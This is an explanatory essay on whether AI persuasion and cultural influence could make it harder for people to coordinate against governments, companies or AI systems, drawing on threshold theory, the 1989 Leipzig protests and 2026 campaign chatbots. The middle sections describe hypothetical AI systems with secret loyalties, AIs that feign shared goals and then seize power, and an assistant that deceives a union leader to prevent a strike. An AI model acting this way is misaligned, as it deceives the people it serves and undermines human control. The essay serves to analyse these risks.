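# Whether AI persuasion and cultural influence could make it harder for people to coordinate against powerful actors

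## How people coordinate against the powerful

A government or large company can usually ignore one unhappy person, but it has more trouble ignoring a general strike, a lost election or a regiment that refuses to fire. Much of what keeps powerful actors in check therefore depends on many people acting together. Since the 1960s, economists, sociologists and political scientists have developed theories about when people manage to do this. Without those theories, it is hard to judge whether artificial intelligence could weaken this check on power.

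A powerful actor here means a state, company, ruling group or AI system whose conduct others can restrain only by acting together. Coordination means many people acting together when each person's willingness to act depends on what the others do. This dependence causes most of the difficulty, and it is why a population can hate its rulers for decades without acting, then remove them within weeks.

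### Why shared discontent is not enough

The classic obstacle is the free-rider problem, which the economist Mancur Olson set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a protest would lower the price of bread. Everyone who eats bread would gain, including those who stayed at home, but only the protesters would lose wages and risk arrest. One more person in a crowd of fifty thousand hardly changes the odds of success, so a self-interested person does best to stay at home and hope that others go. If everyone reasons this way, nobody goes, even though everyone wants cheaper bread. More anger does little to help, because it makes people value winning more without increasing any one person's influence on the result.

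In *Rational Ritual*, the game theorist Michael Chwe (2001) distinguishes free-rider problems from coordination problems. In a free-rider problem, nobody wants to take part, whatever the others do, so organisers have to change the incentives, for instance by punishing those who stay out. In a coordination problem, each person wants to take part if enough others do. Someone who would march with a hundred thousand people but not with ten already has a motive, and needs only assurance that enough others will come. Most real protests probably involve both problems. Chwe points out that even punishing free riders takes coordination, because few people want to do it alone.

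People vary greatly in how much assurance they need, and the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled that variation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must already be taking part before that person joins, the point at which the perceived benefits of joining begin to exceed the perceived downsides. People with a threshold of 0, whom Granovetter calls instigators, act even when nobody else does. In his example, teachers without tenure would have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it.

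In an example from Granovetter, each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but no one joins. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, and opinion in the two crowds is almost identical. Yet Granovetter notes that newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a demented troublemaker watched by solid citizens in the second.

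In general form, let F(x) be the share of the group with thresholds at or below x, and let r(t) be the share taking part at time t. The people taking part one step later are exactly those whose thresholds the current turnout satisfies, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops at a turnout r where F(r) = r. The average threshold appears nowhere in this. What counts is whether the distribution has a gap in the wrong place.

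The example is less unusual than it looks, because raising anyone's threshold by one step in the original crowd breaks the chain at that person. If the person at 40 moves to 41, for instance, turnout stops at 40. If the person is chosen at random, the average turnout is 49.5 instead of 100. But this crowd has exactly one person at every step, and real crowds will rarely depend so completely on each member. With two people at each of the low thresholds, shifting one of them would make no difference. Granovetter's crowd shows that a tiny change can stop a movement, but only evidence from real movements can show how often they are that fragile.

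### What people know about one another

Citizens of a large country mostly can't see who has joined, as people in the square can, so they rely on second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what others think or intend. These beliefs can be badly wrong. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72 per cent thought that most whites in their area did.

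Accurate private information may not be enough for people to coordinate. Suppose each of a thousand workers has read a leaflet calling a strike for Monday. Each will strike only if the rest do, so each needs to know that the rest have read it. The rest face the same doubt, so each also needs to know that the others know everyone has read it, and so on. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In practice, people rarely have to reason through these layers, because eye contact, or a place in a packed stadium, creates common knowledge at once.

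Egypt's bread policy shows how governments can benefit from keeping a grievance out of common knowledge. In 1977, President Sadat tried to raise the price of a loaf, which had not changed for years, and major riots followed. Later the authorities gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Chwe observes that people could notice their own loaf had shrunk but couldn't tell how many others had noticed. He similarly explains that censors target mass meetings, flags and graffiti because these let each person know what everyone else has seen. Obedience also depends on common knowledge. People are more willing to support a ruler when more of the others do, which gives rulers a reason to stage processions before very large audiences.

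People also send misleading signals about themselves. Preference falsification means stating in public a view other than one's private view, because of social or political pressure, and the economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a theory of revolution on it. He places each person's private preference x on a scale from 0 (the government's programme) to 1 (the opposition's), and each person then backs one side in public. Write S for the share of the population that a person expects to back the opposition, with influential people counting for more. Then, with the letters slightly changed from Kuran's,

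backing the opposition is worth O(S) + N(x),

backing the government is worth G(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

O and G stand for the rewards of belonging to the opposition and to the government's side, which grow with each side's size. N stands for the comfort of saying what one really thinks. A person switches to the opposition when its total exceeds the government's. Kuran left the benefit of living under a better government out of both totals because one person's public stance has almost no influence on who rules. This omission builds the free-rider problem into the theory.

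In one of Kuran's examples, nobody publicly opposes the government, and this unanimity sustains itself. But if people came to expect more than 20 per cent opposition, the boldest would switch sides, prompting the next boldest to follow, until public opposition reached 100 per cent. In another example, a fifth of the population completely agrees with the opposition, but nobody joins it publicly because nobody expects others to do so. Kuran concludes that a change in expectations can set off a revolution when conditions are right, whereas a rise in private discontent can help create those conditions but can't set off a revolution by itself.

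That conclusion depends on the assumption that, outside the opposition's own leadership, even the angriest citizens won't act first. Granovetter's instigators do act first, so a change in private views that produced one more of them could start a chain reaction. Still, Kuran's view has some historical support. He cites David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between collective violence and mass discontent in France from 1830 to 1960.

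### East Germany in 1989

The fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including their opponents. Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, attributes the surprise to preference falsification, in which people hid their dislike of these governments and so misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising.

Soviet troops crushed a wave of strikes and demonstrations in East Germany in June 1953. From then until 1989, dissent came mostly from reform-minded members of the elite, according to Roland Bleiker's *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (1993). One exception was the Monday prayers for peace at the St. Nicholas Church in Leipzig. An activist who began attending in 1984, at age 22, told The Wilson Quarterly, in *Before the Fall*, that he had never before heard young people talk freely about politics.

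In the autumn of 1989 people began to gather outside the church after the service to demand reforms. On 2 October the police violently dispersed 25,000 of them. On 9 October 70,000 came, and on 16 October 120,000. Erich Honecker, the country's leader since 1971, lost his post on 18 October. More than half a million people filled the streets of East Berlin on 4 November, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. These are Bleiker's figures. UCSB's timeline *Germany since 1945* (2007) lists only about 50,000 people in Leipzig on 9 October, though its crowds grow from week to week in much the same way.

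Nobody planned the gathering of 9 October, according to the publisher's account of *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, a book on the Leipzig protests. Leipzigers could gather without a planner because they all knew where and when to go. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a place and time a focal point, an option so conspicuous that each person can count on the others to think of it too.

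This looks like a threshold process, in which each Monday's turnout reassured people who joined the next, but protest also became less dangerous in the same months. Mikhail Gorbachev had abandoned the Soviet practice of sending troops to rescue allied governments. Hungary opened its border with Austria on 11 September, and 15,000 East Germans reached the West within three days. Crowd counts alone can't separate the effect of this lower danger from the effect of seeing others protest.

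It is also hard to say how much opposition people had been hiding. Kuran himself warns that after a revolution succeeds, people have good reason to exaggerate how early they turned against the old order. The same caution applies to the 1990 surveys that the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp uses to argue that the protesters had overestimated their chances of changing the regime. If he is right, the mistake helped them, because people who overrate their chances have less reason to leave protesting to others.

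### What the powerful need from everyone else

Protesters can't defeat tanks, but they have power because governments need things from people that they can't easily get by force. Nearly every government needs taxes, workers, and officials and soldiers who follow orders, and elected governments also need votes. The French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued in the sixteenth century that any government, however violent, depends on the tacit consent of its population, which can withdraw it at any time.

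East Germans withdrew their labour by leaving the country. At the peak, about 10,000 left each day, and Bleiker describes industries, public transport and hospitals that collapsed or barely functioned. The government sent in army units, but too few to fill the gaps. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1993) argues that flight and protest together brought down the regime, although previously they had mostly served as alternatives to each other.

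Some people's cooperation matters far more than others'. In Kuran's model, a lieutenant stationed in the capital matters more than a peasant in a remote district, and revolutionaries have generally understood this. During the Iranian revolution of 1978–79, Ayatollah Khomeini told his followers not to fire on the Shah's soldiers and to appeal to their hearts instead. In Petrograd in February 1917, the regiments that normally protected the Tsar were away at the front. Their replacements, mostly new recruits, lost discipline when they faced the crowds, and the dynasty fell in four days.

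Large protests may achieve little when the armed forces stay loyal to the government. *What's the tipping point for revolution?* (Christian Science Monitor, 2009) compares Leipzig with Tehran, where close to a million people demonstrated in June 2009. The government sent a militia against them. At least 20 people died, the police and militia arrested hundreds, and the government stayed in power. Bleiker, too, thinks La Boétie's idea is incomplete, because the effect of withdrawing consent depends on circumstances such as foreign military backing and the strength of civil society. The effect also depends on how much the rulers need the people who withdraw their consent, so machines that could replace workers and soldiers would weaken it.

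### Where AI influence could enter

AI systems now write, talk with people and choose what they see. This could affect coordination by changing what people want, what they believe about others, and whether they can trust and organise with one another.

Influence on what people want is the most familiar of these. Persuasion means changing beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, whether the content is true or false, as an accurate leaflet about wages might. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, as a forged letter from their union might. Experimenters usually report the effect of persuasion as the difference in percentage points between the persuaded group and a control group, either on a scale from 0 to 100 or in the share who act. If 40 per cent of the control group sign a petition and 45 per cent of the persuaded group do, the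 effect is 5 points.

Superhuman persuasion means out-persuading the best human experts at the same task and in the same medium. A system could do this and still fail to change most listeners' minds. Its influence also depends on its reach, which is the share of the intended audience that sees its message or talks with it. If it shifts the people it reaches by 10 points but reaches only 5 per cent of the audience, the average shift across the whole audience is half a point, unless those people go on to influence others.

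Cultural influence is slower than persuasion and doesn't depend on any single argument. It works on values, habits and taken-for-granted beliefs, such as whether people regard striking as honourable or slightly shameful. Such a change could raise or lower a whole generation's thresholds for joining collective action without anyone being argued out of their views. An influence operation, by contrast, is an organised and usually covert campaign to shift opinion or behaviour.

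A campaign can also try to change whether people act on what they already want. Mobilisation means getting people who already agree to act, and demobilisation means getting people who would have acted to stay out. In Granovetter's square, the move from a threshold of 1 to a threshold of 2 is demobilisation. A little more fear of arrest would be enough to cause it, even if the person's view of the grievance stayed the same.

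AI could also change what people believe about others without changing what they want. If each person in the original crowd of 100 counted one participant too few, the person with threshold 1 would see nobody after the instigator acted, and the riot would again end with a single rioter, even though everyone's threshold was the same as before. Fake accounts that make a minority view look like the majority's could cause this kind of error on a much larger scale.

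How a message is delivered matters as well as what it says. During the 1996 Republican primary, callers working for Bob Dole's campaign telephoned more than ten thousand Iowa voters under the name "Iowa Farm Families" and attacked a rival's tax plan. A spokesperson defended the calls by saying they mirrored the campaign's television commercials. Chwe replies that a viewer knows others are watching the same commercial, while a voter who gets a call has little idea how many others got one. A private conversation with a chatbot resembles the telephone call. It might change many people's minds without any of them knowing that the others had changed theirs. That would limit its use for starting a protest but matter much less for preventing one.

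People who know they want the same thing still need trust and organisation to act on it. Information spreads more slowly in a group whose members' friends are also friends with one another, but Chwe finds that such groups are often better at acting together because each member has a good idea of what the others know. *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation* draws on a representative 1990 survey of Leipzig and explains the size of the 1989 demonstrations through groups and personal networks of this kind, together with that year's political events. AI could harm such ties, for instance by impersonating a member or making genuine messages look suspect. It could also do some work that groups now struggle to find people for, such as translating an appeal or keeping a rota for a picket line.

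## The case that AI influence will make resistance harder

Some researchers expect AI to make rulers less dependent on the people they govern and to make it harder for those people to organise against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the central statement of this view, describes a gradual loss of human control, with no coup and no sudden leap in what AI can do. In this scenario, companies and governments keep replacing people with machines because those that refuse fall behind their competitors.

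### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people keep institutions working for them. People apply explicit pressure through votes, boycotts and strikes. They also apply implicit pressure, because an economy or army that runs on human work has to keep its people fed, trained and fairly willing. The researchers suspect that the implicit pressure matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

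Applied to resistance, their argument has five steps.

1. AI systems take over much of the work that people now do, including the work of soldiers, police and officials. Governments then get less of their revenue from people's labour and need fewer people to enforce their orders.
2. Rulers who need people less have less reason to offer them schools, civil liberties or a say in government.
3. Over the same period, AI gives states "unprecedented influence over human culture and behavior".
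4. That influence "might make coordination amongst humans more difficult".
5. People who struggle to coordinate are less able to resist any of this, including the replacement in step 1, which goes further as a result.

The "might" in step 4 is the authors' own, and they kept it in *Position*, the version for the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference.

The argument's first two steps rest mainly on history. States extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, have had less need to do so. Their citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics, while the government can use its income to keep elites and the army loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might come to resemble a rentier state.

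Armies and police restrain governments more directly. If a government badly mistreats the population its soldiers come from, they may mutiny or stand aside while others overthrow it. Individual soldiers can also refuse an order, as the Tsar's did in Petrograd. Replacing soldiers and police with machines would remove both restraints, and Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let a government predict unrest and stop it early. This is their most detailed account of how protest could fail, and it concerns policing much more than persuasion.

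Their account of culture (beliefs, practices, values, art and media) rests on an analogy with evolution. An idea that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with it, which has limited how harmful a lasting idea can be. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create ideas and pass them on without human carriers. Ideas would also change faster, leaving people less time to learn to be wary of harmful ones, as they have with spam email.

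Kulveit and colleagues say little about how such changes would impede coordination, but one plausible way is by reducing common knowledge. They expect people to get more of their news and entertainment from AI systems that personalise it, and neighbours who get different summaries can't easily tell what the others have read. Chwe made the same point about campaign telephone calls. Many people could then share a grievance without knowing that others do.

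Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state protected people from the economic part of this, for instance by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, people would depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer need their taxes. They see a similar danger in asking the state to shield people from manipulative AI content, because the state would need the power to decide what people may say and hear.

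### When a ruler or a company does it deliberately

The outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't require anyone to intend it, but someone might seek it deliberately. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company could use AI to seize a country, even an established democracy. Today even a dictator has to win and keep supporters, but an AI workforce could obey one person from the start. Strikes and civil disobedience might then fail because machines would do the strikers' work, and the new ruler could later replace the people who had helped with the coup.

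In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems into every part of the executive branch and requires them to put presidential directives first. Officials resign in protest and the press objects, but the president continues. Mass resignations would normally cripple a government, but in this scenario they only open up posts that the president already wanted to fill with AI.

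Forethought also describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve the public while working for one person. The head of an AI company could have such systems build successors with the same loyalty, generation after generation, until some of them controlled weapons. Citizens could hardly organise against this, because none of them would know about it.

Persuasion plays a supporting role. Forethought lists it alongside weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and a robot army could take a capital without changing anyone's mind. But coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions, because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Such plotters don't need to win people over if they can keep other commanders and the public unsure for a day or two about what is happening and who else will resist.

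All of this requires AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought published its report in April 2025. Institutions such as governments and armies would also have to be using AI workforces that obey one person, openly or secretly. But a small group with sole access to the most capable AI might not need to wait for that, because it could use the AI to develop its own autonomous weapons. Forethought thinks countermeasures could make the risk very low. For example, it proposes that militaries buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup.

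### When culture drifts and nobody intends it

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) develops the cultural part of the argument, in which there may be no plotter to stop. It defines memetic capture as a process in which AI systems gradually displace people from making, choosing, passing on and arguing about culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can no longer recognise the displacement. AI does this by producing more of what people read and watch, selecting what reaches them, and replacing the friends, teachers and opponents with whom they would otherwise work out their views.

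Sahoo thinks AI influence over culture is more dangerous than AI influence over the economy or the state because people are less likely to notice it. People notice when they lose their jobs or their votes stop counting. But culture shapes what people want, so if AI changed it, they would regard their new preferences as their own and see nothing to resist. For example, if a generation came to find strikes embarrassing, its members wouldn't feel that anyone had taken away their ability to strike.

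Undirected drift would not obviously favour the powerful, though, since a culture could just as easily drift towards rebelliousness. Sahoo's point about friends and opponents gives a better reason for worry, because weaker ties between people would make coordination harder whatever they believed. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* makes this case at more length. It warns that AI companions could replace human company, and that large amounts of machine-made content could crowd out political organising online. As evidence that independent organisations matter, it contrasts Tunisia, where a strong national trade union pushed for democracy after the Arab Spring, with Egypt, where the regime had long repressed or co-opted such groups.

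Sahoo's own evidence is thin. The main example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes threatening persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and the text became available to train later models. Kulveit and colleagues, who use the same example, note that a few lines of prompting could make another company's model behave like Sydney. This suggests that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to others through published text, but it doesn't show that anyone's values changed. Companies also noticed the pattern and now usually adjust their products to prevent it. Sahoo also says that recommendation algorithms radicalised politics and shifted elections over the 2010s, but cites only two works from 2014, which were too early to measure effects over the whole decade.

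The idea of a loss that hides itself raises a further difficulty. If people who complain are evidence of capture and people who don't complain are evidence of deeper capture, nothing could count against the theory. Sahoo partly avoids this by proposing measurements that don't rely on complaints. One of them is the share of social time that people spend with other people:

π = H / (H + A),

where H is time with humans and A is time with AI systems. Someone who spends nine hours a week with friends and one with a chatbot scores 0.9. A falling score would show that AI was taking up more of people's social lives, but researchers would still need to find out whether those people had become less willing or less able to act together.

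### When AI systems persuade on their own behalf

A third possibility is that AI systems have aims that people wouldn't endorse, and talk people into helping or standing aside. Those who worry about this often stress people's trust in AI more than superhuman persuasion. Suppose the president of a union uses an AI assistant that has given her good advice on pay offers and labour law for two years. It also summarises her members' emails and runs their surveys. If it told her that support for a strike was weak, she would probably believe it, and most of the evidence she could check would come through the same assistant. It could discourage her from calling a strike by misleading her about her members' views, without changing her own view of the employer.

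There are several reasons to doubt that AI influence will make resistance harder. Human advisers have always misled leaders, and most governments have survived it. If an AI system misled its users, a second system might expose it, unless the two shared an aim. People have also been trying to persuade one another, and to avoid being fooled, throughout history, so AI may have less room to improve on humans at persuasion than at mathematics. But a human adviser serves one leader and can work only so many hours, while copies of a single AI model could advise thousands of unions, along with the employers and ministries they deal with.

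Like any ruler, an AI system that couldn't yet run power stations and factories by itself would also depend on human cooperation, which people could in principle withdraw. Once it could run them, it would have much less need to persuade anyone. Forethought describes how a human coup could lead to AI systems taking power, if the plotter relies on systems that only pretend to share the plotter's goals and later seize power for themselves.

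Direct evidence is scarce here too. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) cites documented delusional episodes among people who used chatbots intensively, and connects them with systems that flatter and agree too readily. These cases suggest that a chatbot can strengthen a vulnerable person's harmful beliefs, even without having any aim of its own. They involve isolated individuals rather than organised groups.

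### Which steps have already happened

Most of the argument is still a prediction. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers have received about 60 per cent of US national output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. When they wrote, the US economy still depended heavily on people, so step 1 had not happened on a national scale.

The historical evidence for step 2 comes from oil, not AI. Norway complicates the comparison because it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. However, it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it kept taxing its citizens and relying on their work. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall, but it doesn't show whether they could survive if workers were generally no longer needed.

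Step 3 has begun, in that governments have the tools. Georgetown Security Studies Review describes facial recognition used to identify and punish protesters, Chinese software that monitors criticism of the regime on social media, and AI-assisted Chinese propaganda against the governments of Taiwan and the United States. A government can have these tools without changing a population's values with them. Steps 4 and 5 are inferences about what would follow if the tools worked.

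### If AI is only modestly persuasive

The decline in people's bargaining power doesn't depend on persuasion. A government with its own income and machines that obey it could ignore a well-organised strike even if no chatbot had ever talked to the strikers. The general conclusion that resistance becomes harder would therefore hold even if AI could barely change anyone's mind. The narrower claim that AI *influence* makes it harder is less secure because it depends on the earlier steps, and a simple model with invented numbers helps show how much.

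Let s be the share of workers who strike, and d the share of national output that stops if all human workers stop. The strike then costs s × d of output. If the government gives in when it loses 20 per cent of output, the strikers win when

s × d ≥ 0.2, or s ≥ 0.2 / d.

When people do all the work, a strike by 20 per cent of workers is enough to succeed. When machines can keep half of output going, 40 per cent of workers must strike. When machines can keep 80 per cent going, every worker must strike, and above that level no strike can succeed.

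Suppose 42 per cent of workers would strike, but an AI campaign persuades a few to stay at work, reducing the figure to 39 per cent. In the first economy, the strike still stops 39 per cent of output, nearly twice the 20 per cent it needs to win. With half the output automated, the campaign reduces the lost output from 21 per cent to 19.5 per cent, so the strike narrowly fails. Once d, the share of output that depends on workers, falls below 0.2, the campaign is a waste of money because even a strike by every worker would fail. Weak persuasion can therefore change the result only when a contest is close, but automation can make a contest close that people would once have won easily.

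The model treats all workers as equally important, although losing a few hundred grid engineers might hurt a government more than losing a hundred thousand shop assistants. It also leaves out how each person's decision affects the next person's. In a crowd as finely balanced as Granovetter's, one early joiner's decision could determine whether many others join, so weak campaigns by the powerful and by the organisers could have equally large effects. Modest persuasion therefore favours the powerful only if they can use more of it than their opponents can, or if preventing a movement is easier than starting one.

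People have the most power to slow or shape automation before it has gone far, while d is still high. Influence that only delayed their response by some years could therefore leave them much worse off, even if it changed nobody's opinion permanently.

### Whether people would fight back first

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks accounts like this one leave out the public's response. He mainly objects that the feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* all run in one direction, so that each loss of human influence leads to another. He argues that a realistic account would also include feedback that slows the process. For example, layoffs might anger people, and that anger might lead to unions, parties and laws that limit automation.

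Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the Swing Riots of 1830–34, in which crowds destroyed threshing machines. In its 2023 strike, the Writers Guild of America contested the use of AI and demanded protective rules. Jedlička notes that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. He also thinks that the public's interpretation of events can matter more than the facts. For example, people may mobilise against AI if they blame it for layoffs that bad management caused.

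Attempts at influence could also backfire. Jedlička draws on reactance theory, which holds that when people feel someone is threatening a freedom they value, they are motivated to restore it. A government that was too obvious about using AI to discourage protests might provoke them. He expects other people to grow attached to AI companions and defend them, so he predicts conflict between "AI-loyalists" and their opponents rather than a united public.

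Jedlička's term "social singularity" refers to a break in social life caused by people's expectations of very advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists. If enough people act on those expectations, they could redirect or halt AI development. In that case, predicting gradual disempowerment could help prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues could make some good replies to Jedlička. They don't quite assume a passive public, since they ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they discuss strikes, boycotts and revolution, which they claim would become less effective. They also say intervention is still possible, which is compatible with the response Jedlička expects. But he is right that they hardly explore what a serious conflict over AI would look like or how it might end.

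They could also answer that Jedlička's historical examples come from societies that still needed their workers. The machine-breakers faced employers who wanted fewer textile workers and farm labourers but still needed some. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived, and that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. He also accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that a sufficiently advanced AI might foresee or steer upheavals. Sahoo could add that reactance requires people to notice that they are losing something. This reply works better for slow changes in taste than for layoffs, which are hard to miss.

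The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, as uprisings often have. The two sides mostly disagree about whether that would happen while people could still punish a government or a company for ignoring them. If a revolt came after machines had taken over most essential work, the protesters might be as numerous as those in Leipzig and still have far less labor to withhold.

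## The case that persuasion will change little in practice

Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI influence could make coordination harder assumes that AI can influence people outside a laboratory. Sceptics mostly accept that AI argues well once someone is listening, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that it beat champion debaters and professional canvassers. But they doubt that it will influence many people in practice, because few spend much time listening to political arguments from strangers, whether human or AI.

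In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that nothing in the real world matches the laboratory results. He considers only AI that argues with people directly, and sets aside other routes, such as an AI that controls what a platform recommends.

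### Why it is hard to get a hearing

A message has to reach people before it can persuade them. Experiments skip this step because they recruit people who have agreed to the conversation, which gives the AI advantages that a canvasser on a doorstep lacks. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion". The participants volunteer their attention and treat the AI as trustworthy by default, and he suspects that they hold their beliefs less firmly than people who would refuse to take part.

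Exposure also varies far more than persuasiveness does. By Tadepalli's account, the AI systems in the debating experiments moved people's views about 5 points more than the human experts did. That is an impressive lead, but a campaign that gets replies from 1 per cent of voters could have ten times as many conversations if it got replies from 10 per cent. Better arguments are unlikely to increase its influence that much.

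Generating text is now extremely cheap, but campaigns still have to pay to put it in front of people. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the expense of reaching voters is included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving of roughly a quarter to a half is unlikely to transform politics by itself.

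Sceptics also expect people to discount messages from sources they don't know. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* quotes an Ohio voter who sometimes gets five political texts a day and says she can't tell who sends them. But in an experiment with 1,601 Americans, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* that readers were just as persuaded when they knew a machine had written the message. People may still discount a message from a party they dislike or a number they don't recognise, and labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't test those reactions.

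Rival messages can also offset each other. If a union's chatbot moves workers 3 points towards a strike and the employer's chatbot moves them 3 points away, support for the strike ends up where it started. This argument applies well to a competitive election, in which both parties can buy the same tools, but poorly to a government that blocks its opponents' messages or arrests the people who send them.

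### What campaigns achieved before chatbots

Well before chatbots could canvass voters, political scientists had found that campaigns persuade very few people. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments and added nine of their own. In experiments like these, a campaign contacts voters chosen at random, and researchers compare them with similar voters it didn't contact. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

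They did find exceptions. Researchers who measured opinions straight after early contact could detect a shift, but it faded before election day. Campaigns also had some success against candidates with unusually unpopular positions when the campaigns invested heavily in identifying persuadable voters. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

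These exceptions matter for coordination because deciding whether to join a strike is often more like voting on a ballot measure than in a general election, since many workers will have no party line to follow. A short-lived effect may also be enough to stop a protest. If the police in Leipzig had made people nervous enough to stay at home on Monday 9 October, it would hardly have mattered for that day's march if the fear had worn off by the following weekend.

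Political advertisements have a small effect on people who actually watch them. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver*, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people in 59 survey experiments. On average, an advertisement moved people's rating of a candidate by about 0.05 on a five-point scale, or a little over 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in battleground states and elsewhere, so it is unlikely that the advertisements had large effects on particular groups.

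David Rand of Cornell, who helped run one of the experiments on voters, told Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that conversations with AI had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political advertisement. But if an advertisement shifts people by a little over 1 point, a conversation still shifts them by only 4 or 5, and this was among people who agreed to talk.

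Efforts to get supporters to vote, rather than to change their minds, have often had small effects too. Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* describes experiments on letters that its volunteers sent to voters in that race. One set of letters raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points and another by 0.1 points, an effect too small to interpret. About 69 per cent of the second group voted anyway, compared with 33 per cent of the first. Vote Forward concludes that the money and media attention around the race had already mobilised many of those voters, so its letters could add little.

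### AI campaigning in the 2026 US elections

The 2026 US midterms were the first in which campaigns could use chatbots to talk with voters on a large scale. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes AI agents that work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of text conversations a day. Campaigns use them to record what voters care about and sometimes to try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a candidate in West Virginia, used them even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

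A campaign that uses a chatbot to persuade voters may end up talking to few of them. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, Defend Our Courts, a group that supported the liberal judge Chris Taylor, hired the campaign chatbot company Convos. The group texted voters it had identified as undecided and offered them a virtual assistant that would answer questions about Taylor's record. It told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). Deseret News (2026) also reports more than 10,000 conversations, in less than three weeks.

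The group and the vendor that reported these figures both had reasons to make the project look successful, yet by their own count fewer than one person in a hundred replied. The figures don't show whether anyone who replied voted differently. Taylor won easily, so the chatbot is very unlikely to have decided the race.

Other vendors' figures are similar. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another texting firm, told NPR that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both claims could be true if each voter got five or ten texts, or if many replies were too short to count as conversations. CMOtech US reports that two more companies, aKillion and Subtext, claim a peak response rate of 4.77 per cent. They describe this as nearly five times the industry standard, which would put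 the standard at about 1 per cent.

| Campaign or vendor | Sent | Replies or conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts and Convos (Wisconsin Public Radio) | Texts to over 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 | About 0.9% |
| Vector Political (NPR) | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 | 0.8–1.2% |
| aKillion and Subtext, one campaign (CMOtech US) | Nearly 71,000 texts | About 1,400 | 2% |
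| One midterm campaign (Tadepalli) | – | – | 1.7% |

It makes sense that AI hasn't raised these rates much. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. However good the AI is at arguing, it can't persuade someone who has deleted the message. Santalucia said that 10 to 20 per cent of those who respond exchange ten or more texts, but in Wisconsin that would have been perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 people out of 1.1 million.

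The reply rate slightly understates the reach of the texts, because people can read and remember a message without answering it. But for those people the text works like a very short advertisement, and the AI's skill in conversation adds nothing. Jessica Alter, whose organisation Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that texting worked until campaigns overused it. She doubts that AI is the way to "rescue channels that people already hate".

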